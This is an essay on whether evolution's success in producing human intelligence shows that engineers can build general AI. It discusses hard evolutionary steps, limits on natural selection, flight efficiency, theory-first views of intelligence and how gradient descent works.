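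Astronomers may be able to decide between these views. If there are no hard steps, planets with life should usually develop oxygen-rich air once they are old enough. Watson expects we will almost certainly not find such planets, because he thinks oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step. Oxygen alone wouldn't prove him wrong, since it can build up without life, but oxygen with a gas such as methane would be strong evidence against his view.

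### The steps an engineer would have to repeat

Much of this luck, if it was luck, doesn't matter for AI. Engineers don't need to recreate the origin of life, photosynthesis or complex cells, because they already have computers. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life could be rare even though it appeared early on Earth, but this affects the search for aliens rather than the prospects for AI. The argument from evolution therefore needs only the steps an engineer would have to repeat to have been easy, not the whole evolution of human intelligence.

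The neuron might be one of those steps. Humans and octopuses inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, so octopus intelligence can't show that a good nervous system was easy for evolution to find. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models predict the behavior of single neurons impressively well, but could still be missing something subtle that matters.

Timing might not reveal this kind of luck either. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, that the first design to appear takes over, and that only one design in a million can ever support human-level intelligence. Most planets would then reach a dead end. The lucky ones would pass this step quickly, so their history would contain no long wait as evidence of their luck. Hanson calls a step like this "try-once". Engineers are in a better position because they can abandon a design that fails and examine neurons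 that already work.

The other step that could matter is the one from clever animals to people. Watson counts it as hard because he sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. If the first such species keeps out its rivals, that would explain why no others have joined us, but not why none came before us. Mills and colleagues, writing a few months before Watson, were less sure that this step was hard. They note that other animals have nearly every ability behind human technology to some degree, including tool use, abstraction and learning passed down the generations. They also raise the possibility that intelligence like ours evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. The abilities of other animals do show that evolution had the ingredients available,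 but combining them could still have been hard.

Timing can at least limit how many hard steps are likely to have happened recently in our evolution. Suppose there were seven and the last one produced people. In the model, the other six are equally likely to fall anywhere in the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them falls in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is less than 1 percent. For the 560 million years since the wormlike ancestor, the chance is about 55 percent, so the clever animals are better evidence than timing for that longer period.

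Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the truly hard transitions were the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and in these two cases the interpreter depends on the code. A cell reads its genes with molecular machinery it builds from instructions in the same genes, so evolution had to arrive at both together. Prokopenko and colleagues present this as a conjecture, supported by mathematical models of signaling. If they are right, one of the hardest steps, language, came very late, but it may not be an obstacle for engineers, who can give a machine the languages people already speak.

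### How much of the argument is left?

Even if human intelligence was a lucky accident, it would still show that such intelligence is possible, because one example is enough. But luck would weaken the inference that engineers are likely to succeed because evolution did. How much depends on how one reasons about observers. The inference is barely weaker under the self-indication assumption and more so under the self-sampling assumption, though evidence from Earth's history then restores some of its strength.

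To see roughly how much, take a reader who thinks that at most one step was hard and divides her confidence as follows:

- No step was hard: 40 percent.
- The hard step came before neurons: 20 percent.
- It was the neuron, or something else in the nervous system of the wormlike ancestor: 10 percent.
- It came between that ancestor and clever animals: 15 percent.
- It came between clever animals and people: 15 percent.

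At this point she is 60 percent confident that engineers would face no hard step, since they can ignore any that came before neurons. Octopuses, crows and elephants almost rule out a hard step between the worm and clever animals. When she rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100 percent, her confidence rises to about 71 percent. Different starting figures would give a different result, but the increase will usually be modest, because these animals provide no evidence about whether there was a hard step in the evolution of the neuron or between clever animals and humans.

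The remaining doubt weakens the ceiling on how much computation is needed more than it weakens the general idea that intelligence is a manageable problem. An engineer who finds a better method than natural selection may never need the luck that evolution needed, but one who can only copy natural selection needs the same luck at every step she repeats. If only one in a million planets with clever animals goes on to produce people, she should expect to simulate that stretch of evolution about a million times before it works, which raises the ceiling on that part of the computation by the same factor.

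## Where can engineers outdo natural selection, and where can they not?

How far engineers can outdo natural selection depends on which of its inefficiencies they can avoid and on whether it had advantages they lack.

### Why natural selection is an inefficient way to design minds

Being clever is only one way for an animal to leave more descendants. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a cleverer brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefit. Learning also does little for an animal that will probably be eaten before it can use what it learns. Much of selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, which keep evolving in response to parasites. An engineer who evolves computer programs can reward reasoning alone, starting with easy tests and gradually making them harder so that every small improvement raises the score.

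The same lethal mutations also keep occurring, and they kill their carriers every time. A programmer who notices that a change always crashes the program can stop trying it and avoid similar changes.

Natural selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that any small change would make worse, even though some large change would make it better. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) suggests that the human appendix is an example. It does little for us and can become fatally infected, so our ancestors would probably have been better off without it. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so people with a slightly smaller one would have been more likely to die young. Natural selection might be able to remove the organ only in a single step. A surgeon can remove it that way because she can start from the result she wants and work backwards.

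The way inheritance works prevents natural selection from producing some good designs. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious anemia. Where malaria is common, it would be best for everyone to have exactly one copy. But when both parents have one copy, each child has a one in four chance of getting two, so natural selection can't produce such a population.

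Evolution must also build with living cells. Proteins work in water and can exert only weak chemical forces. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond takes about 20 times the energy released by the reaction that powers most enzymes. That makes diamond teeth very unlikely to evolve, however useful they would be. They also think evolution probably could not have added fast silicon chips to the brain.

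### When is an evolved design easy to improve?

Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about drugs and genetic changes that might enhance people. They recommend asking, before anyone tries such an enhancement, why we haven't already evolved to have its effect. If nobody can think of a good answer, the enhancement may well have a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answers.

One reason engineers can sometimes outdo natural selection is that circumstances have changed, and the best tradeoffs have changed with them. Our ancestors were often short of food, so a brain that used more energy could have been dangerous. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal. Many people now have plenty to eat and access to caesarean sections, so a somewhat larger or more active brain might do more good than harm. Some skills that hardly mattered to hunter-gatherers are also valuable now.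 In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) say they wouldn't be surprised if fairly minor changes to the brain greatly improved people's ability to do formal mathematics, because there has been little selection for it.

The second kind of answer is that we want something different from what natural selection favors. Contraception, for example, reduces the number of descendants people have, but many people are glad to have it.

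The third is that evolution couldn't produce the trait, or hasn't had time to. Bostrom and Sandberg point to local optima, the limits of living cells, and how slowly a good mutation can spread. By their figures, a mutation that increases fitness by 0.1 percent takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years in humans, to spread from 0.01 percent of the population to half of it. A mutation with a 10 percent advantage takes only 92 generations.

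These answers are less encouraging for someone who wants to build a mind from scratch. The first two don't require us to be better designers than evolution. Bostrom and Sandberg compare them to fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads, or turning a BMW into a crude device for collecting rainwater. Those changes are easy only because the car already exists, whereas an AI developer has to build the mind itself, unless she copies a brain. So the three answers give better grounds for thinking that machines could exceed human abilities than that engineers will soon match them.

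Bostrom and Sandberg are cautious about the third answer for a similar reason. They note that evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers can't do with the latest technology. In the 2021 version, Bostrom and colleagues add that as technology advances, it will become more reasonable to expect engineers to beat evolution.

### How fast can selection add information to a genome?

We can also judge natural selection by how much information it adds to a species in each generation. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of a couple who have 16 children, only two of whom survive and breed, which keeps the population steady. Halving 16 three times leaves two, so selection can add at most three bits.

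In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), Worden defends a general version of this limit that he derived in 1995. If each couple has N offspring on average, the long-term limit is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. That is one bit for four offspring per couple, and only about 19 bits for a fish that lays a million eggs. Worden counts only information that shows up in the body or in behavior. For example, a species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed over many generations.

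This limit lets us estimate how much information selection could have added to the human line since it split from the chimpanzee line. Six million years is 240,000 generations of 25 years each. At one bit per generation, that makes 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, about as much as 5,000 words of plain text. The human genome has about three billion letters, each holding up to two bits, so its total capacity is about 750 megabytes. Some of the 30 kilobytes must have gone to traits unrelated to the brain, such as immunity and walking upright.

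Worden concludes that the human brain is mostly an enlarged primate brain with very little new design. If he is right, a developer whose AI matched a chimpanzee would have most of the design needed to match a human. But the remaining design could still be hard to find, even if it amounts to only a few bits. For example, a 40-bit password is only five bytes long, but guessing it could take a trillion attempts.

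The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex makes the limit far higher. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then only the fitter half breeds. Because sex shuffles the parents' genes, the children's fitness varies by roughly √G. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about √G, and shuffling restores the variation for the next round. Worden puts G at about 10⁸ for people, which would allow up to 10,000 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could set every position in roughly 10,000 generations, or 250,000 years. The limit would then barely constrain what selection could have done in the last six million years.

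Worden replies that it is absurd to add up the effects of genes in this way. If a cell needs a chain of chemical reactions and one enzyme doesn't work, it doesn't matter how good the others are. This is a reasonable objection to MacKay's model, but it doesn't show that Worden's own limit holds. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit, which is higher than the early ones by a factor of the population size. Evolution can approach this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Worden's figure fits the opposite case, in which selection is so strong that a gene is certain to take over. Genetic studies suggest that many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, so weak selection on each gene is probably common.

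In an example with an effective population of 10,000 people and modest selection, Hledík and colleagues calculate a limit of 600 bits per generation. Over 240,000 generations, this would be 18 megabytes, or 600 times the estimate from Worden's limit. They doubt that humans gained information this quickly, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier progress.

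The true figure for the human line could therefore be well under 30 kilobytes or much more, and there is reason to be wary of exact limits. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that the human genome could contain at most 25 megabytes of information, but a computer simulation contradicted his calculation. These figures also leave out culture, an omission that *No Speed Limit For Evolution* criticizes in Worden's work. Children learn language and tool use from other people, which greatly extends what humans can do without adding anything to their genes.

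Engineers who use genetic algorithms face the same kind of limit. Hledík and colleagues note that the maximum rate is proportional to the population size, which in a genetic algorithm is the number of designs it has to test.

### What evolution had that engineers lack

Evolution made up for its inefficiency with an enormous number of trials. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. A laboratory that tested a billion designs every second would need more than 30 trillion years to test 10³⁰. But most of those creatures were microbes, which have no brains, so they were not trials of brain designs.

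Evolution also ran each trial in the real world, which it got "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it, whereas an engineer needs computing power to simulate an environment. If she evolves a swimming robot in a simulation without waves, the winning design may sink in a real lake. She can test real robots instead, but then she has to build and repair them.

Living things also have to find their own energy, heal their own injuries and keep functioning while they grow. This restricts what evolution can build, but it has led to abilities that few machines have, such as growing new parts the way a bird grows new feathers.

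Engineers still copy animals, which suggests that evolution has found some designs they can't easily improve on. Energy Daily reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave $700,000 to a project to develop drones that soar like albatrosses. The birds turn into the wind to gain height, find faster air as they climb, and can cover great distances this way with little effort. But copying also helps engineers, because they can study an albatross without repeating the evolution that produced it.

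Medicine shows how hard it can be to work on an evolved design. Doctors usually only want to repair a body that used to work, which should be easier than improving it. Yet Bostrom and Sandberg cite a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900.

### Animals against aircraft

The research group AI Impacts planned to compare engineers with evolution across many technologies and use the results to forecast AI. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidate problems, including jumping, pumping blood, detecting light and storing energy. For each problem, the group wanted to know how long engineers took to reach half of nature's best performance, to match it, and then to double or triple it. It also wanted to know how efficient the first machine to match nature was, how much longer engineers took to produce a more efficient one, and how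 closely the design resembled nature's. The page still describes the project as having no results.

The group did publish figures on flight. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines and used two measures. One was the distance flown per unit of energy. The other multiplied this distance by the flyer's mass, so that heavy aircraft weren't penalized for their weight. AI Impacts added a tenth machine, the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S, in October 2022. These are the average estimates for six of the twelve flyers:

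| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per unit of energy (m per kilojoule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model airplane) | 0.12 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

Before the Zephyr, the best animal was more efficient than the best machine on both measures. The albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the Boeing 747 on the measure that included mass. On the measure of distance alone, the monarch was at least 3,000 times as efficient as the best machine, a model airplane that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. The blog post *Flights of wonder* sums up the results as "Evolution mostly won" and adds that a monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometers on the energy in a quarter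 of a raspberry.

The Zephyr appeared to change this. It scored 50 times as high as the albatross when the measure included mass, although the monarch was still about 200 times better on distance alone.

But the Zephyr's higher score depends on AI Impacts leaving out the energy a flyer collects on the way, from wind or sunlight. To fly level in still air, an aircraft must spend at least 9.8 joules per kilogram per meter, divided by its ratio of lift to drag. The Zephyr's score of 111.7 would therefore need a ratio of about 1,100, while the best gliders manage about 70. Nearly all of its energy must have come from uncounted sunlight. The albatross also gets uncounted energy from the wind, but far less. None of the machines that carry all their own fuel has matched the albatross.

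The distance measure has a different problem: it mostly rewards being small. A monarch butterfly weighs less than a gram and carries no passengers, so a tiny drone would be a fairer comparison. AI Impacts wanted to include some tiny drones but couldn't find the data. It regards all its results as weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve, partly because none of these animals and machines was optimized purely for energy efficiency.

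Still, engineers have made aircraft more efficient. When the measure of efficiency takes mass into account, the Wright Flyer of 1903 was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross, while the 747-400, which entered service in 1989, was nearly four times less efficient. But even the Wright Flyer could carry a man, who weighed more than any living bird that can fly.

### Power first, efficiency later

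Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay on birds and planes, argues that we should expect progress in this order. He compares the power-to-weight ratios of engines and bird muscle. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up. He concludes that engine power largely determined which decade it arrived in, even if the Wright brothers' insights determined who got there first. The match may be less exact than it looks, because some of his figures for steam engines include the weight of a whole locomotive and so understate the engines' power-to-weight ratios.

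An animal usually can't make up for a wasteful design with extra power, the way Moravec's flying roof shingle does. Kokotajlo points out that a brain ten times as big would need ten times the energy and make birth much harder. Childhood can't easily become ten times longer either, because predators would have more time to eat the child. Evolution therefore tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even where simple, wasteful ones would do the same job.

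So the brain would probably be intricate and efficient even if engineers could build general AI from something much simpler and larger. People who think general AI is far off often point to a remarkable feature of the brain that machines lack. Kokotajlo replies that they also need to show that general AI requires this feature and that engineers won't soon find a way to produce it. For example, birds can take off from rough ground and flap their wings, but airplanes are useful without doing either.

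The best candidate Kokotajlo considers for such a feature is the ability to learn from little data. A machine that needs a lot of data might get enough practice at driving trucks, but not at running companies, where mistakes are expensive and the world changes before it has learned much. He thinks this is a good argument but isn't convinced, because he suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft would have to be as energy-efficient as birds.

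Kokotajlo is right that the brain's intricacy is poor evidence that AI is far off, but it isn't evidence that AI is close either, since we would expect an intricate brain in both cases. The comparison with engines is also easier to make in hindsight. We now know that power-to-weight ratio was crucial for flight, but we are less certain what the equivalent is for intelligence. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence and would like to know whether it was typical.

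Across these examples, engineers often overtake nature first in raw performance, such as how much weight a machine can lift, and later or never in efficiency and self-repair. A plausible reason is that engineers can buy more fuel and hire mechanics, while an animal that wastes energy may starve. But the measurements come from a single technology, and AI Impacts chose its twelve flyers informally. It admits that it included several of the planes "for reasons that are now obscure".

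Other problems on its list might show a different pattern. One is the work of the liver, for which doctors still depend on transplants. A liver has to carry out many chemical processes at once inside a living body, and extra power doesn't make that simple. Intelligence seems closer to flight, because an answer or a plan is just as useful if it comes from a machine that is large, uses a lot of energy and can't heal itself.

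## Must engineers understand intelligence before they can build it?

The history of flight suggests that engineers can make up for a poor design with extra power. People who think engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it doubt that this would work for AI. They argue that a faster computer doesn't help someone who doesn't know what program to write.

### Deutsch on new explanations

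The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, holds the theory-first view but has no doubt that general AI is possible. In an essay abridged on the Oxford Martin School's site (2012), he argues from the universality of computation. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can imitate anything the laws of physics require an object to do, to any level of detail. The brain is a physical object, so some program would make a computer do what a brain does. This argument goes further than the existence proof, which left open whether only living tissue could be intelligent. But it doesn't show how to find the program, and Deutsch thought that nobody in 2012 was better at writing it than Alan Turing would have been.

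Deutsch thinks programmers lack a theory of how people create new explanations. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) gives his criterion that a good explanation is hard to vary. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, and changing the details of this explanation would make its account of the seasons wrong. A story about a god's moods is easy to vary because it would fit any weather.

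Most programming starts from a specification. Someone writing a program to convert temperatures can say in advance what the right output is for every input. Suppose she instead wants a program that explains dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps hold galaxies together. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online discussion of the longer version of the essay, quotes his argument that she can't list the acceptable answers. If she could, she would already have created the explanations herself, and the program's output wouldn't be new. She needs an algorithm that can create explanations, and Deutsch thinks she can't write one without knowing how explanations are created.

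Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that engineers can't avoid having to understand general intelligence by training or evolving programs and keeping the ones that score best, because it has no automatic test. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell from a conversation whether the other party is a person or a machine. The judge has to be able to think, so a computer couldn't do the judging unless somebody had already built a general AI. People could judge instead, but Deutsch sees no reason to expect that a program which fools them for longer is closer to being a person. He concludes that developers will have to stop training programs to meet a testable objective.

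This objection is serious because trial and error works only if the searcher can tell which failures are closer to success. Moravec's scheme of perfecting sub-assemblies one at a time also depended on being able to tell this. One participant in the online discussion proposed generating random theories of dark matter and checking them against the data. Another compared this to a Go program that would play perfectly if it could finish considering every possible sequence of moves.

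A third reply in the discussion is better. A test can help without identifying general intelligence with certainty, as long as it gives some information about which candidates are more promising. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who can do physics. So Deutsch's argument gives engineers a reason to doubt any particular imperfect test, but it can't show that all such tests are useless.

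Deutsch's own account of human evolution supports both sides of this dispute. He argues that prehistoric people used their creativity mainly to copy their elders, since copying a complicated skill means guessing what each step is for. In his view, they invented too little over hundreds of thousands of years for natural selection to have favored them for inventing. If he is right, an observer looking for inventions would have seen almost no progress while the ability to invent was evolving, but selection for copying was enough to produce that ability.

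He also doubts that the missing theory is very complicated. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He finds it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though it will have to be one of the best ideas ever. A commenter objected that intelligence might need four components, of which chimpanzees already have three. The genetic differences would then indicate only the size of the fourth, but engineers would have to supply all four.

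The small gap raises another problem for Deutsch. Evolution crossed it by trial and error in about six million years, so engineers who had built the equivalent of an ape might be able to cross it the same way. Deutsch considers evolving general AI from "ape-type AIs" in a virtual world. He objects that this would cause vast suffering, and that nobody knows how to stop the creatures from settling into a culture that suppresses new ideas. The suffering is a reason not to run the experiment, but it doesn't make the experiment more likely to fail.

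### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Deutsch expects engineers to succeed once they have the right theory. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that no adequate theory is possible. In outline, the argument of Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), is this:

1. The only way to engineer general AI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
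2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system, so general AI is impossible.

They compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that engineers will never match even a crow.

*An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) uses "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", such as a steam engine doing its normal work. A fixed set of variables describes the engine, and it works the same way wherever it is. Its pistons pass through the same states repeatedly, so a long enough record shows how they will behave in future. A playground full of children is a complex system. When a child learns a new game, her behavior varies in a way that nobody was measuring before,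 and a pattern that held all morning can vanish for any number of reasons. More data wouldn't solve this, because even a very long record of the past may not represent what happens next. This is a reasonable worry about machine learning, which depends on training examples that represent future cases.

However, Landgrebe and Smith concluded from it in 2021 that nobody would ever build a conversational program that responds as spontaneously as a person over a long period. Chatbots have since made this look wrong, which suggests that a program can hold a conversation without the kind of model Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

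They also say that if engineers build a working device by trial and error, a mathematical model of it exists or somebody can construct one. Their example is the language model GPT-3, an algorithm with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). But the developers got that algorithm by training the model, so they didn't need it beforehand. A complete list of the parameters is also not a theory of how the system works.

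Intelligence emerged in nature without anyone designing it, but Landgrebe and Smith reject Chalmers's premise that people can produce whatever evolution produced. They argue that every organism has a drive to survive and reproduce, and that nobody knows how to engineer that drive or to imitate evolutionary pressure outside artificial settings such as a Petri dish. They add that evolution is more complex than intelligence, so emulating intelligence directly would be easier than emulating evolution. In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, Deery similarly argues that an animal's survival needs shape its intelligence and that AI developers have to provide some equivalent, which he thinks they currently can't do.

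A genetic algorithm doesn't need candidates with a drive to survive, though, because the program itself copies the high scorers. Engineers also don't have to copy all of evolution to use selection. Deery's point is harder to answer, because someone still has to choose what to reward.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies to the book by separating two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that mathematicians know of no way to model complex systems, or that no such way could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, but Rapaport thinks their evidence supports only the first. He contrasts this with the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof applies even to programs nobody has invented yet, because it derives a contradiction from the assumption that a program that can do this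 exists. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof, and cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever appear.

Rapaport also denies that engineers need a perfect model. A balloonist can fly without calculating the path of every atom of gas. People get by with partial knowledge too, though they sometimes miss a pun or respond badly in an emergency. General AI only has to fall within the range of human ability, and it needn't work the way a brain does. Saba, in *AI without Fear*, adds that some programs behave in ways no known mathematics can model, yet they run on ordinary computers.

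These replies defeat the claim of impossibility, but they don't show that existing methods will work. Rapaport himself doubted that statistical learning would be enough on its own. He compared Landgrebe and Smith to people who argue that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, even though a rocket can get there.

### Is theory necessary, or does it make AI safer or cheaper?

The claim that engineers need a theory of intelligence could mean that they will never succeed without one. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, so such understanding is not always necessary. Someone who holds this strict view can therefore argue only that every route without a theory would take more resources than people will ever have, or more luck than they can expect.

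A more moderate claim is that engineers might get general AI to work without a theory of intelligence but couldn't rely on it. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that such a car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

Engineers can measure that without a theory, but it takes a great many trials. If a car has a chance *p* of causing a death in each mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. To be 95 percent confident that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, engineers would have to see it drive about 300 million miles without a death. They might have to start again after changing the software.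 The result also holds only for roads like the ones in the test, so Landgrebe and Smith's worry about unrepresentative data applies most strongly here. With a good theory, engineers could predict what the car would do in situations they had never tested.

The weakest claim is that a theory of intelligence reduces the resources needed to build it. Few people would deny this. People disagree about how large the reduction is, and whether engineers would have enough resources to do the work without a theory.

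### Trading knowledge for computation

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, takes a position between the theory-first view and the idea that fast computers are enough. He argues that general AI becomes possible when the available computing power meets the amount required, and that the more people know about cognition and algorithms, the less computing power they need. People seldom lose this knowledge, so the requirement falls over time while the supply of computing power grows.

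We can write this as a condition. Let C(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the computing power that general AI requires given that knowledge. Engineers can build general AI once

C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Good graphs of C exist, but Yudkowsky complains that nobody can draw graphs of the other two, and that studying the brain or evolution doesn't provide them.

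How long it takes to close the gap in computing power depends on both its size and how fast knowledge improves. Suppose, for illustration, that general AI now requires a million times more computing power than anyone has, the supply doubles every two years, and better knowledge halves the requirement every two years. The gap then shrinks by a factor of four every two years and closes in 20 years. If the gap is a factor of a billion, closing it takes 30 years. If it is a million but knowledge stops improving, closing it takes 40 years.

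Knowledge might not reduce the computing power required at a steady rate, either. Yudkowsky considers an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given task every two or three years. He says this implies that programmers using only the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, which beat top Go professionals in 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He finds that hard to believe. Some tasks may be impossible with any realistic amount of computing power until a particular discovery is made.

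The views in this debate differ on the shape of the curve R(K). For Deutsch, the requirement is hopelessly high until somebody has the crucial idea, then drops to a modest level. Someone who thinks theory only saves money would expect it to fall gradually as knowledge grows. The cost ceiling applies where engineers know nothing about designing minds and have to repeat evolution. Even if that ceiling holds, the crucial idea could still be necessary at any amount of computing power that people could actually buy.

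### Steam engines, aircraft and the atomic bomb

Engineers have often built things before they had a good theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine by 1712. Sadi Carnot didn't publish his analysis of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics took shape around 1850. Newcomen did benefit from seventeenth-century experiments showing how strongly air presses on a vacuum, since that pressure drove his piston, but he had no theory of heat.

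He could manage without one because even a bad engine was useful. Early engines turned only about 1 percent of the heat from their fuel into work, but mine owners with plenty of cheap coal bought them anyway. James Watt then noticed that the engine wasted steam by cooling and reheating its cylinder at every stroke, so he added a separate condenser. Carnot's work eventually led to a formula for the highest possible efficiency, 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For an engine running between 100°C and 30°C, this is about 19 percent. By the time engineers could calculate how much room for improvement they had, they had been building engines for more than a century.

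The steam engine also supports the more moderate claim about reliability. Boilers kept exploding throughout the nineteenth century, and a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people in 1865. Better materials, inspections and safety codes did more to prevent explosions than thermodynamics did, so the knowledge that makes a machine safe may differ from the theory that explains why it works.

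The Wright brothers had more theory than Newcomen, but it was incomplete and partly wrong. They calculated the lift of a wing with a standard formula:

lift = k × area × speed² × C

Here k is a constant for air, and C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. Each test was far quicker than building another glider and produced a number they could use. They also worked out that k was about 0.0033 instead of the accepted 0.005, which by itself cut the predicted lift by a third. They learned from the tests which wings worked best, but not why. Mathematicians were only beginning to develop the modern theory of lift, and the brothers flew in 1903 without it.

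The atomic bomb is the best historical case for the theory-first view. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, in December 1938, and physicists soon realized that it might set off a chain reaction. If each fission causes *k* more on average, one fission leads to *k*¹⁰⁰ in the hundredth round. This is nearly 14,000 if *k* is 1.1, but about 0.00003 if *k* is 0.9. Someone who piled up uranium without knowing any physics could therefore come very close to a self-sustaining reaction and see nothing happen. The physicists knew to count neutrons, the particles that carry the reaction from one nucleus to the next, and this told them how close they were while their piles were still too small to sustain a reaction. The material for a bomb took huge factories years to produce, so blind trials were not feasible. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on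 Hiroshima without first testing that design at full scale.

The bomb differs from the engine and the airplane in how many resources each trial takes and in whether a near miss looks better than a hopeless failure. When trials take few resources and near misses are visible, engineers can improve a design without knowing why it works, using measurements in place of a theory, as the Wrights did with their tables.

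These examples are all successes, however, and alchemy shows the risk of generalizing from them. For centuries, people tried to turn cheap metals into gold. Their trials were inexpensive, and some seemed to make progress because the metal turned yellow. But the yellow color didn't bring them closer to making gold, because turning one element into another requires changing the nucleus, which no chemical treatment can do.

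AI resembles the steam engine more than the bomb. Experiments on small models are fairly cheap, although the largest training runs are not. Developers can score each system on many tests, and a system well short of general AI can still be worth paying for. Deutsch would say AI resembles alchemy. In *Knowledge Creation and AI*, a summary of one of his talks, Siskin reports Deutsch's view that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

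According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. If developers ever got such a system by training it to do well on tests, the strict version of the view that engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it would be false, even if nobody could yet explain how the system worked.

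## Has machine learning removed the need for a theory of intelligence?

Modern AI developers write down an objective, choose an architecture (the general layout of a network and the calculations it can do) and collect data. A computer then searches for a version of the network that scores well on the objective. This process neither reruns evolution nor requires developers to design a mind part by part. Developers write the search procedure, but they usually can't say how the resulting network does what it does. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure.

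### How gradient descent works

The usual search method is gradient descent. A neural network, as Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes it, consists of many simple units and the connections between them, all with adjustable parameters. For a language model, training goes roughly like this:

1. The network starts with random parameters.
2. It takes in some text and gives a probability to each word that might come next.
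3. A formula converts the probability *p* that it gave to the actual next word into a penalty, or loss, of −ln *p*. The loss is about 3 if *p* was 5 percent and 0.7 if it was 50 percent.
4. The program calculates the gradient, which tells it how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly.
5. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more text.

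The rule for each parameter *w* is

new *w* = old *w* − η × (rate of change of the loss with *w*),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Take a "network" with a single parameter that predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by *w*. The training example is *x* = 2, *y* = 6, and the loss is the square of the error. If *w* starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the loss is 16. The loss changes at a rate of 2*x*(*wx* − *y*), or −16, so with η = 0.05 the parameter rises to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.1. The parameter approaches 3, the right answer, although nobody told the program that the answer was 3.

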